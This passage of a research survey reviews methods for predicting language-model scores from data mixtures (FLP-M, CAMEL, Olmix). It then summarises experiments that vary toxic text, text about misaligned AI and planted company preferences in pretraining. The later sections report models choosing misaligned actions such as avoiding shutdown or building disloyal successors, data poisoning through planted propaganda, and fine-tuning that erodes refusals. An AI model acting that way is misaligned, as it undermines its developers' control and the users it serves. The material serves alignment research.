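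TriviaQA was the exception, with errors of 20% to 30%. Its scores jumped from below 12 to above 28 as models grew from one billion to three billion parameters, and only one of the small models had more than one billion. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to this gap in model sizes and suggest training a few models of intermediate size. That may be only part of the explanation, because the network's error on TriviaQA in the table above was just 0.4%. If those figures come from the actual losses, as in the rest of that comparison, the network converted loss to score accurately. The large errors would then have come from small errors in the predicted losses, because TriviaQA scores change steeply with loss.

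The target models were larger than the small models, but they used only code shares that the small runs had covered. The main test therefore shows that FLP-M can forecast for a larger model trained on a mixture that the small runs covered. It doesn't show how well the method forecasts for a code share that no small model was trained on.

### Choosing a share of code

Chen and colleagues did try new code shares in a smaller experiment with one-billion-parameter models. They used FLP-M to predict the score on each benchmark at every code share from 0% to 50%, in steps of one percentage point. On four of the six benchmarks, the predicted score either rose or fell across the whole range, so the best share was at one end. The predicted score peaked at 1% code for RACE and 22% for ARC Challenge.

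They then trained a one-billion-parameter model at each of these two shares. Each did better on its benchmark than all six models of the same size from the original runs. If the mixture made no difference, each new model would have a one in seven chance of coming first, and both would do so about one time in 49. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the chosen shares are good, but weaker evidence that they are the best, because the nearest models for comparison were at 0% and 10% for RACE and at 20% and 30% for ARC.

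The 1% for RACE is also somewhat suspect because the formula behaves so badly near zero that it can make the first trace of code look extremely valuable. That flaw would tend to put the peak at the smallest share above zero, even if the true best share were, say, 4%.

A developer also has to pick one mixture for all tasks, so it can't use both the 1% and 22% shares. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence on the compromise. It collected 92 open base models and trained decision trees to predict their benchmark scores from size, architecture and data. More code was associated with higher scores on HumanEval but lower scores on ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and LAMBADA, and the drop on language tasks appeared above 20% to 25% code. The paper concluded that 15% to 25% code was a sensible balance.

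Published models differ in many ways besides their share of code, so a pattern among them could have other causes. The same team therefore trained 460-million-parameter models on controlled mixtures for 10 billion tokens each. Their benchmark losses largely agreed with the pattern, and about 8% code was best for language tasks alone. The 22% share chosen for ARC using FLP-M is within the range that team recommends as a balance, but above its best share for language tasks. The two teams used different corpora, model sizes and measures, any of which could explain the gap.

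### Worse forecasts with a fixed mixture

The five domain losses do not always give better forecasts than their average, even though they contain more information. Chen and colleagues returned to their first experiment, in which every model trained on the same mixture, and used domain losses to forecast the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The forecasts were much worse than those from the average loss.

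The reason is that models trained on one mixture have domain losses that rise and fall together. Suppose that in every small run the code loss is exactly half the text loss. Then the formulas

Score = 100 − 20 · L_text

Score = 100 − 60 · L_text + 80 · L_code

give identical scores for all the small models, and no fit can tell them apart. Their forecasts for a large model can differ a lot, though. If the first stage overestimates the code loss by 0.02, the first formula is unaffected, while the second is off by 1.6 points. It also has the absurd implication that a model gets better as its code loss rises. Predicting five losses instead of one gives errors like this more chances to enter, and a network with 22 constants has more freedom than a straight line to settle on a bad formula.

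Varying the mixture removes much of this ambiguity, but with only two sources, the small runs can vary only the proportion of code. Some of the five losses, such as those on Wikipedia and general web pages, may still move together as that proportion changes, and then their separate weights remain guesswork. Chen and colleagues used only two sources to limit the computation required.

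## CAMEL, a forecast across five data sources for a 55-billion-parameter model

FLP-M covered two data sources and a target model of 7 billion parameters. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), Li, Gu and Zhang extended two-stage prediction to five sources and a model of 55 billion parameters. They combine their mixing law, CAMEL, with a sigmoid function that predicts downstream behavior from many losses at once. The mixture they chose this way scored higher than those chosen by four other methods, but its lead over the runner-up is small enough to be noise.

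The models in CAMEL are *mixtures of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of parameters. The target model has 55 billion parameters but uses only 1.2 billion of them, its *active* parameters, for each token.

Li and colleagues varied the mixture only in *mid-training*, a late phase in which developers give more weight to high-quality data. They first trained each model on the compute-optimal number of tokens, then on another 20 billion tokens with varying proportions of English text, Chinese text, code, mathematics and "knowledge" (textbooks, academic writing and reference works). Their results therefore don't show how well the method would work for a mixture used from the start of pretraining.

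### How a model divides its capacity

Like the law of Dai and Zheng, CAMEL assumes that different kinds of content compete for a model's limited capacity. These kinds don't have to match the sources, since a statistics textbook, for example, contains both facts and mathematics. The fit works out how much of each kind every source contains. If t_ij is the fraction of kind i in source j, and r_j is that source's share of the mixture, the *effective weight* of kind i is

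η_i = Σ_j t_ij r_j

Five kinds gave the lowest prediction error. The loss on each kind falls as the model devotes more capacity m_i to it:

L_i = C_i + A_i/m_i^a_i

Training lowers the average loss over the mixture. Li and colleagues therefore assume that it settles on the capacities that minimize Σ η_i L_i while adding up to the model's total capacity M. At that point, moving a little capacity from one kind to another gains nothing, so an extra unit has the same value λ everywhere:

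η_i · a_i · A_i/m_i^(a_i+1) = λ

Solving for the capacity gives

m_i = (η_i · a_i · A_i/λ)^(1/(a_i+1))

Adding capacity for one kind of text brings diminishing returns, so rare kinds get more than their proportional share. In an invented example with two equally difficult kinds and an exponent of 0.3, a kind that makes up 10% of the text gets 16% of the capacity, and one that makes up 20% gets 26%.

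Putting these capacities back into the loss on held-out text, and using model size for M, gives the mixing law:

L = C + Σ_i K_i/(η_i^α_i · M^β_i)

In the derivation, β_i equals a_i, and α_i equals a_i/(a_i + 1). If a_i is 0.3, doubling the model's size cuts that kind's removable loss by 19%, and doubling the kind's effective weight cuts it by 15%. Each term here depends on both mixture and size, whereas the additive law of Shukor and colleagues has separate terms for them.

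### The two assumptions

The value of λ depends on the whole mixture. To simplify λ, the derivation assumes that the exponents a_i are nearly the same for all kinds of content and that the effective weights change only mildly from one mixture to another.

Li and colleagues motivate the law with an experiment that casts some doubt on the first assumption. They trained a small, a medium and a large model on the same mixture of mathematics and knowledge. Going from small to large improved the mathematics loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, but it improved the knowledge loss 4.3 times as much. They concluded that as models grow, their capacity for each kind of data doesn't grow in proportion.

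However, if the exponents were equal, the formula for m_i would divide the capacity in the same proportions at every size, and the two ratios would match. So the exponents for mathematics and knowledge probably differ by more than a little. The difference may matter less in practice than in the proof, because the fitted law gives each kind its own exponent.

### A source raised from near zero

The fitting runs easily satisfied the second assumption. At each model size, Li and colleagues trained on a hand-designed reference mixture and on ten variants, each raising or lowering one source's share by a fifth. A source with a 10% share would have been tested only at 8%, 10% and 12%.

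Raising a source from 0.1% to 5% multiplies its share by 50. Its effective weight may barely change if the other sources already contain plenty of the same content, but it rises about fifty-fold if they don't.

The law remains accurate over such a jump in the two-kind example above, where using it and solving the allocation exactly both give a drop of about 59% in removable loss. Estimating the law's constants is harder. The fitting runs can barely distinguish exponents α of 0.23 and 0.30, because their predictions differ by only about one percentage point when a weight rises by a fifth. After a fifty-fold rise, the two exponents leave 41% and 31% of the removable loss, respectively.

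The model might also learn nothing from a small source. CAMEL can't represent this, because its formula makes the loss infinite at zero capacity, so every kind of content gets some capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), two of whom went on to develop CAMEL, had already found such a case in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birth city. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, and accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, the models didn't improve even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

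Their explanation also relies on limited capacity, but with a different loss curve. Equally common facts each reduce the loss by the same amount, so if web text offers a greater reduction per unit of capacity, the model learns none of the facts. A larger model has already learned the more valuable patterns in web text, so rarer facts become worth learning. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the minimum frequency needed for learning was inversely proportional to model size to the power of 1.15. CAMEL's target is about eight times as large as the largest model used to fit its forecast, so at that rate it could learn facts about 11 times as rare, which the small runs could miss. The exponent might differ for mixtures of experts.

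A source's share of the mixture doesn't fully determine what a model learns from it. When Gu and colleagues removed half the biographies from one dataset but kept the dataset's share the same, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37%, because the remaining biographies appeared twice as often. Real sources contain facts that appear at many frequencies, so their overall loss curves may look smooth even if a model learns each fact only when it appears often enough.

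### Two hundred losses in one number

For each benchmark, the link is

Acc = C + A/(1 + exp(k·L + B))

This is the sigmoid link, except that k·L, a weighted sum of losses on different validation sets, replaces the single loss. C is the floor, and B shifts the curve sideways.

Li and colleagues found that accurately linking loss to benchmark performance required more than 200 validation sets. They argue that a benchmark such as MMLU draws on several abilities, including recalling facts and reasoning, so no single loss captures all of them.

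But they fitted these weights, more than 200 of them, to only 80 checkpoints, so many different sets of weights can fit equally well. The predictions were also accurate on 20 other checkpoints, which shows that the link doesn't fit only the first 80. All 100 checkpoints came from the same collection, though, so this is a weaker test than forecasting a much larger model, where those sets of weights could give different predictions.

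Forecasting 200 losses from the mixture would require very many constants. CAMEL avoids this by treating k·L as a single loss. In an invented example with three validation sets, a model has losses of 1.8, 1.2 and 2.4, and the weights are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, so k·L is 6.6. If C = 0.25, A = 0.65 and B = −6.4, the predicted accuracy is 54%. For each benchmark, the developer calculates k·L for every fitting run and fits the mixing law to those values.

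This works because, in the capacity model, every validation loss is a weighted sum of the same few terms, one for each kind of content, so a weighted sum of the validation losses has the same form. Unlike FLP-M, this approach doesn't need to predict each loss separately.

### The hourglass plan

Each run provides several checkpoints for fitting the link between loss and downstream behavior, but fitting the mixing law requires a separate run for every mixture. Li and colleagues had 66 runs available, 11 mixtures at each of six sizes, from 590 million parameters (12 million active) to 7 billion (150 million active).

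CAMEL compares five ways of dividing a limited compute budget among these model sizes. The best was the "hourglass", which starts with runs at the smallest and largest sizes and then fills in toward the middle. This makes sense because points far apart determine a trend better than points close together. The smallest runs also take little compute, and the largest are the most similar to the target model.

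The comparison tested forecasts for a model with roughly 1.7 times as many active parameters as the largest model used for fitting, with results averaged over ten random selections of runs. For that model, CAMEL also predicted loss more accurately than the exponential law or the laws of Shukor and colleagues. The final target was eight times as large, so these tests are weaker evidence of how the plan and the law perform at full size.

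### Scores on the target model

Li and colleagues used each method to choose a mixture, trained the 55-billion-parameter model on each mixture, and compared the results. The "small-model" mixture is the best one found on small models, with no adjustment for model size. The hand-designed mixture is the best of many recipes tried directly on the target model. Individual scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Weight | Hand-designed | Small-model | Exponential law | Shukor and colleagues | CAMEL |
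|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 20% | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 10% | 53.5 | 52.9 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 55.3 |
| BBH | 15% | 42.9 | 43.7 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 45.5 |
| GSM8K | 15% | 65.2 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 69.3 |
| MATH | 15% | 32.5 | 33.6 | 39.3 | 39.9 | 37.2 |
| HumanEval | 15% | 35.4 | 45.0 | 35.3 | 42.1 | 45.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 10% | 63.7 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 62.8 | 65.3 |
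| Weighted score | | 0.496 | 0.514 | 0.519 | 0.526 | 0.532 |

CAMEL's lead over the laws of Shukor and colleagues comes almost entirely from HumanEval, where the three-point difference is about five of 164 programming problems. Without HumanEval, and with the other weights scaled up, the exponential law comes first with 54.8%, followed by CAMEL with 54.6% and Shukor and colleagues with 54.5%. The small-model mixture gets 52.5% and the hand-designed one 52.1%. The table is therefore much better evidence for using a law that extrapolates across model sizes than for preferring CAMEL to the other two.

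In the comparison, CAMEL used the hourglass plan while the other methods divided their runs evenly among model sizes, so part of any real advantage could come from the plan. The comparison tested whether the chain picks good mixtures, but not whether its predicted accuracies for the 55-billion-parameter model were correct.

### Whether 0.6 points is more than noise

Li and colleagues reported no repeated runs of the target model, so the variation between runs has to be estimated from other work. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values, and tested them on all of CAMEL's seven benchmarks except C-Eval. Combining their results using CAMEL's weights, and treating the benchmarks as independent, gives a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.5 points for the difference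 between two runs. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 0.6 points or more, in either direction, about 10% to 20% of the time.

The noise could be lower in mid-training if the runs being compared start from the same pretrained model. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter run on three separate datasets. The average score over ten tasks varied by about 0.1 points, although individual tasks varied more and none involved writing code. If CAMEL's weighted score were that stable, a 0.6-point gap would be convincing.

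Li and colleagues also chose mixtures for three specialized goals, and CAMEL beat the laws of Shukor and colleagues by 0.3 points for mathematics, 0.8 for code and 0.6 for knowledge. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, CAMEL would win all four comparisons about one time in 16. A small advantage is therefore plausible, but confirming it would still require repeated runs.

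A check that takes less compute would be to measure how much scores vary between the last checkpoints of a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that this variation correlates closely with the variation between runs with different starting values or data orders. They also found that two-stage forecasts tend to be less accurate on benchmarks where the target model's scores are noisier.

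### A best mixture that changes with size

As models grew, CAMEL's best mixture for the balanced goal contained more knowledge data and less mathematics and code. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models absorb general knowledge more efficiently. The threshold that Gu and colleagues found is one possible explanation, since a larger model can learn facts that a smaller one would not.

But competition for capacity can't explain the shift on its own. Dai and Zheng studied nearly the same capacity model and proved that if the goal is to minimize a fixed weighted average of domain losses, the best training mixture uses those same weights at any model size, because training then minimizes exactly that average. In their account, real optima differ from those weights because of the noise term in their law, which favors domains that are harder to learn.

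In CAMEL, the sigmoid link could also shift the best mixture. As a model approaches the ceiling on one benchmark, further reductions in loss raise its score less, so the best mixture moves toward data that helps with other benchmarks. The training schedule may contribute too, because every model got the same 20 billion tokens of mid-training. If initial training followed the usual rule of 20 tokens per active parameter, mid-training used about 80 times as many tokens as initial training for the smallest model, but slightly fewer for the target. The actual token counts may differ, but a mixture suited to a phase that makes up most of a model's training could easily be wrong for a shorter final phase.

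Dai and Zheng provide separate evidence that a developer can predict such a shift. They fitted their law to 122-million-parameter models and used it to compute a mixture for a one-billion-parameter model. That mixture gave the same test loss as one from the additive law, even though the additive law's fit included runs at the target size.

### Olmix, a simpler method without a size term

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method they used for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The method fits a version of the exponential law to the task loss on each of 52 tasks, then searches for the mixture with the lowest average task loss. It does not predict accuracy from loss. It also has no term for model size, so, like RegMix, it relies on mixtures keeping their ranking as models grow.

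That held fairly well in their tests. Rankings from 30-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.90 with rankings at one billion parameters, compared with 0.73 for one-million-parameter models. Liu and colleagues had reported a higher figure, 97%, for one-million-parameter models, but Chen, Murray and colleagues checked the public code for that work and found that its "1M" model was closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also ranked mixtures well in their own tests.

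They also found that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. They recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m sources, or 18 for five. The best formula also depended on the number of runs. With 24 sources, a version of BiMix fitted best with 25 runs, and the exponential law fitted best with 75 or more. This may be one reason research groups disagree about which law is best.

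Olmix penalizes mixtures that move away from the sources' natural proportions, because choosing the mixture with the lowest predicted loss tends to favor forecasts that are too optimistic. The penalty made the predicted loss worse but improved the actual results at one billion parameters. Olmix also limits how often training can repeat a source, typically to four times, because a mixture with 40% code is of little use if it requires repeating the same code eight times.

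Developers also add or revise sources while a model is in development. Olmix can then keep the proportions among the unaffected sources and recompute only the rest. Over five such changes, this took 216 small runs instead of 832 and kept 95% of the improvement in task loss.

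## Experiments that vary harmful or misaligned text in pretraining and measure behavior

The chains described so far all end in a test score. Researchers who study how pretraining data affects behavior usually leave out the loss. They train models on different amounts of harmful or misaligned text, then measure how toxic the output is or which of two actions a model picks. Their results still help show whether loss could have worked as the intermediate step. For that, the loss would need to change when the mixture changes, and models with the same loss would need to behave the same way.

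### Toxic forum posts

Developers often filter toxic pages out of pretraining data, which somewhat reduces toxic output. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing the most toxic 9% of the Pile reduced measures of toxic output by an average of 18%. The filtering also made the model about 1% worse at recognizing toxic text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Li and colleagues who developed CAMEL) added toxic text instead in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few limits on content. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

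Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, which contains statements about minority groups, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains unfinished sentences that tend to lead to toxic endings. A classifier scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

Li and colleagues also tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful output. *Steering* shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on example answers, and *direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains it to favor the better of two answers. The table gives toxicity on Toxigen and the loss on ordinary web text.

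| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model at first but less toxic after every treatment. The same pattern held on Real Toxicity Prompts, where the 4chan model scored 15 points worse than the clean model before DPO and 17 points better after it. Strong steering exaggerates the gap because it raised the 4chan model's general loss much more than the clean model's. With medium steering, the losses were similar (2.85 for the 4chan model and 2.88 for the clean model), and the 4chan model's toxicity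 was still far lower, at 8.2 compared with 19.8. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was under two points, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the treatment.

After DPO, toxicity on Toxigen fell from 38.9 with no 4chan posts in the pretraining data to 33.9 with 5%, 27.5 with 10% and 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%.

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how a model stores concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define a concept's *entanglement* as its largest overlap with any other concept, where 0 means the directions are at right angles and 1 means they lie along the same line. In tiny models that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. Their entanglement fell toward the average as they became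 more common.

If toxicity is rare in the training text, the direction that represents it in the model's activations probably overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so pushing against it disturbs them too. With more toxic text, the direction becomes more distinct and easier to suppress. As evidence, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of individual attention heads, which are small components of the model. Average accuracy was 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts. This gain is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering changes only the 30 best. The explanation fits steering better than DPO, because DPO doesn't act on a chosen direction.

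Loss on general text would have been almost useless for forecasting these results. Adding 10% 4chan posts raised the loss on web text by only 0.02, while toxicity rose by 8 points on one dataset and 15 on the other. Benchmark scores also barely changed, with the average over eight tests staying between 51% and 52% at every share of 4chan posts and MMLU between 31.2% and 32.8%.

Loss on 4chan posts would almost certainly have fallen as their share of the pretraining data rose, so a developer could have used it to predict the toxicity of the base models, with lower loss indicating higher toxicity. After DPO, however, lower loss would have gone with lower toxicity up to a share of about 15%, and with higher toxicity beyond that. A developer who relied on the relationship fitted to base models would have chosen the corpus with no 4chan posts, which produced the most toxic of the five models after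 DPO.

### Text about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied what the training text said about AI. They hypothesized that a base model told to act as an AI assistant imitates the AI systems it has read about. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. Some models also got synthetic articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and acted either badly or well. These texts made up about 1% of the data in each phase. For another model, they used keywords to filter out most text about AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents.

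To measure behavior, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned option always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 scenarios, and they kept the other 1,503 to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

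Every model then went through the same post-training (supervised fine-tuning and DPO). The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action in the scenarios that the documents covered. The last column takes the gap between each model and the one trained on ordinary text, and divides the gap after post-training by the gap before.

| Text about AI | When it was added | Base model | After post-training | Part of the gap that survived |
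|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 44.7% | 34.9% | |
| Mostly filtered out | | 30.9% | 30.8% | 30% |
| Extra misaligned | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | Reversed |
| Extra misaligned | Mid-training only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 43% |
| Extra misaligned | After mid-training | 73.5% | 45.7% | 38% |
| Extra aligned | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 61% |
| Extra aligned | Mid-training only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 28% |
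| Extra aligned | After mid-training | 0.9% | 15.2% | 45% |

Text about well-behaved AIs greatly reduced misalignment, even in scenarios that no document covered. In those scenarios, adding the text throughout training cut the base model's misalignment rate from 39.6% to about 6%, and the rate after post-training from 29.2% to 9.6%. Adding extra misaligned text throughout training did not raise the base model's rate in those scenarios.

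The percentages of the gap that survived post-training are rough because the researchers prompted the base and post-trained models differently. The base models' prompts described them as an AI, but the prompts used for the post-trained figures in the table did not. When a system prompt told the post-trained models that they were AI assistants, the model that got aligned text throughout kept 81% of the gap instead of 61%.

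The model that got misaligned text throughout was 6 points worse than the ordinary one as a base model, but 8 points better after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier for post-training to remove, much as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. That can't be the whole explanation, since the two models that got misaligned text late stayed about 10 points worse than the ordinary one. The timing may matter, or the result may be chance, because the cost of training limited the researchers to one run per condition. They also couldn't explain why this model's misalignment fell sharply at the start of mid-training, when the share of misaligned text in its training data hadn't changed.

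Adding synthetic text late in training changed the base models more than adding it throughout, even though the models with late additions got only 500 million synthetic tokens, less than 0.1% of all their training text, while the others got about 5.5 billion. A mixing law that takes only the overall share of synthetic text as input would predict the opposite.

Tice and colleagues reported behavior and benchmark scores instead of losses, so their results don't show whether a loss would have predicted misalignment. Loss on general web text probably wouldn't have, because about 99% of the text was the same across the training mixtures. Loss on documents about AI might not have either, because the aligned and misaligned documents described similar situations, and the aligned ones often mentioned the bad option before the AI rejected it. Training on either kind could therefore lower the loss on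 text about AI, although the aligned documents led to a misalignment rate of 9% and the misaligned ones to 51%.

The loss on the aligned answers to the scenarios would be a better choice. With only two options, it should closely track which one a base model picks. But no single monotonic function could convert this loss into the rates after post-training, because the models' order changed. The ordinary model and the one given misaligned text throughout swapped places. The two models given aligned text also swapped, with the rate rising from 9.2% to 13.2% for the model that got it throughout and from 6.0% to 24.2% for the model that got it only in mid-training.

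Ordinary benchmarks would also have been a poor guide to misaligned behavior. After post-training, the ordinary model and the one that got misaligned text last both averaged 49% over seven tests, but the second chose the misaligned action 11 percentage points more often. Models given aligned text averaged between 45% and 47%. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but when the aligned text was added throughout, ARC-Easy fell from 85% to 74% and PIQA from 66% to 55%. With one run per condition, it's hard to know how much of these large drops the text caused.

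A forced choice between two written options is also a narrow test of behavior. General stories about friendly AIs, which didn't resemble the test scenarios, helped much less than the targeted documents. When the researchers fine-tuned four of the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained with extra aligned text. OLMo 3, a public model of similar size with no such text deliberately added, chose the misaligned action only 15.2% of the time after its own post-training, so better ordinary training may achieve much of the same effect.

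### Planted preferences in public discussions

Much smaller shares of text can change a base model's behavior. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of five sizes on data in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens came from planted text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on chat and safety data that contained none of the planted text.

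They measured the preference by comparing the probabilities a model gave to two completions that were identical except for swapped company names. The table shows how many points the planted text moved the preference, compared with a model of the same size trained without it.

| Model size | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% | Part that survived at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
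| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

At a share of 0.1%, the effect on base models was about the same at every size, but less of it remained after fine-tuning in the larger ones. The exact percentages for the two largest models are not very informative. As the share rose a hundredfold, the shift in the fine-tuned 709-million-parameter model went from 1.5 points to 2.7 and then to 0.9, which looks like noise around a small effect.

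The base models' shifts follow the number of planted tokens more closely than those tokens' share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant 20 times as many planted tokens for the largest model as for the smallest. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 280,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points. With ten times as many planted tokens, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. A law fitted to the smallest model's results by share would therefore predict a 3-point shift for the largest model at a share of 0.001%, but the actual shift was 11 points.

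Average loss on web text would almost certainly not reveal a change to one token in a thousand or fewer. But the preference score compares two losses, one for each completion, so a developer could fit a mixing law to their difference. This would be close to measuring the behavior itself, and it could work well for base models.

The two-stage prediction would fail after fine-tuning unless the link from loss to behavior also took model size into account. The smallest and largest base models had nearly the same shift at 0.1%, so a link fitted to the smallest would forecast about 7.6 points for the largest after fine-tuning, but the actual figure was 2.6. Post-training is therefore a separate source of error from the mixing law and the link.

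### How much survives post-training

Tice and colleagues used a model five times as large as Graf and colleagues' biggest, and between 28% and 61% of the gap survived post-training in every case except the reversed one. This counts against reading Graf and colleagues' results as evidence that post-training removes nearly everything from large models. The amount of text could explain part of the difference, since Tice and colleagues added at least 500 million tokens, while Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model got at most about 50 million. The aims of post-training may also matter, since Tice and colleagues' safety examples mostly covered misuse by people and so did little to address deception or power-seeking by the AI.

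Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily post-training can override what a model learned from earlier text. They had models of up to 110 billion parameters choose crews for trading ships. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-trade charter even when it costs money, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice.

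When the two goals conflicted, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. The model's loss on text about the charter might therefore have stayed low while its behavior reversed, although Baines and colleagues didn't test this.

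The earlier text had a larger effect where the fine-tuning examples gave no guidance. Two of the charter's seven rules never came up in the fine-tuning data, and the model followed them 53% of the time if it had trained on text about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. So how much of an effect survives post-training seems to depend as much on what post-training covers as on the amount of earlier text.

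Data at the very end of pretraining can also have an effect that tests detect only later. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a one-billion-parameter model that was partway through pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then gave all six copies the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

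After supervised fine-tuning, the copies' refusal rates were within about one percentage point of each other. DPO on general preference data then lowered all of them, by 32.2 points for the copy trained on web pages and 24.0 for the one trained on safety text. The other four copies gained little or no protection compared with the web-page copy, and the safety text helped only if it came last. A prediction chain that perfectly forecast refusal rates after supervised fine-tuning would still have missed the 8-point difference between the web-page and safety-text copies that appeared after DPO.

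That result may not hold for fully trained models. The copies had trained on only 49 billion tokens before the split, so the last 500 million tokens were about 1% of the total. The effect nearly disappeared when Lu and colleagues made the final portion a much smaller fraction of training.

### The shape of a dose curve

Fitting a curve to behavior requires testing many doses of the text being varied, and these pretraining experiments tested few. Li and colleagues tested six, Graf and colleagues tested three plus a clean baseline, and Tice and colleagues mostly compared some extra text with none.

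*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses small models and artificial tasks to test more levels of misaligned data with little compute. It varies the share of pretraining data that shows a misaligned version of each task, then fine-tunes on narrow misaligned examples and measures how far the misalignment spreads. The share made little difference for easy tasks, but on a hard task misalignment spread further as the share rose. If real behaviors differ in the same way, a curve fitted to one would be of little use for predicting another.

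Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so researchers can test more doses and get a more detailed curve. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The doses aren't comparable with those above, because the experiment fine-tuned a model that had already been through post-training instead of varying the pretraining data. But it shows how irregular such a curve can be.

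One of Kaplan's tests measured how often the model turned down resources, access or freedom that it didn't need for its task. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, with reasoning switched on and off. The table shows how far the rate fell below that of a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

| Harmful share | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
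| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

With reasoning off, the behavior got steadily worse as the dose rose, but with reasoning on, it hardly changed up to 75% and then dropped at 90%. A developer who had tested reasoning models only up to 75% would have had no warning of the drop. The exact dose at which the drop occurs is uncertain because Kaplan trained only one model at most doses, but the runs at 90%, 95% and 99% all showed it. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, behaved like Qwen with reasoning off, falling 18.6 points at a dose of 75% and 30.6 at 100%.

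With reasoning off, fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 points. A dose curve for refusals therefore has to start from a model fine-tuned on harmless data, because measuring from the original model would count a drop that any fine-tuning might cause as an effect of the harmful answers.

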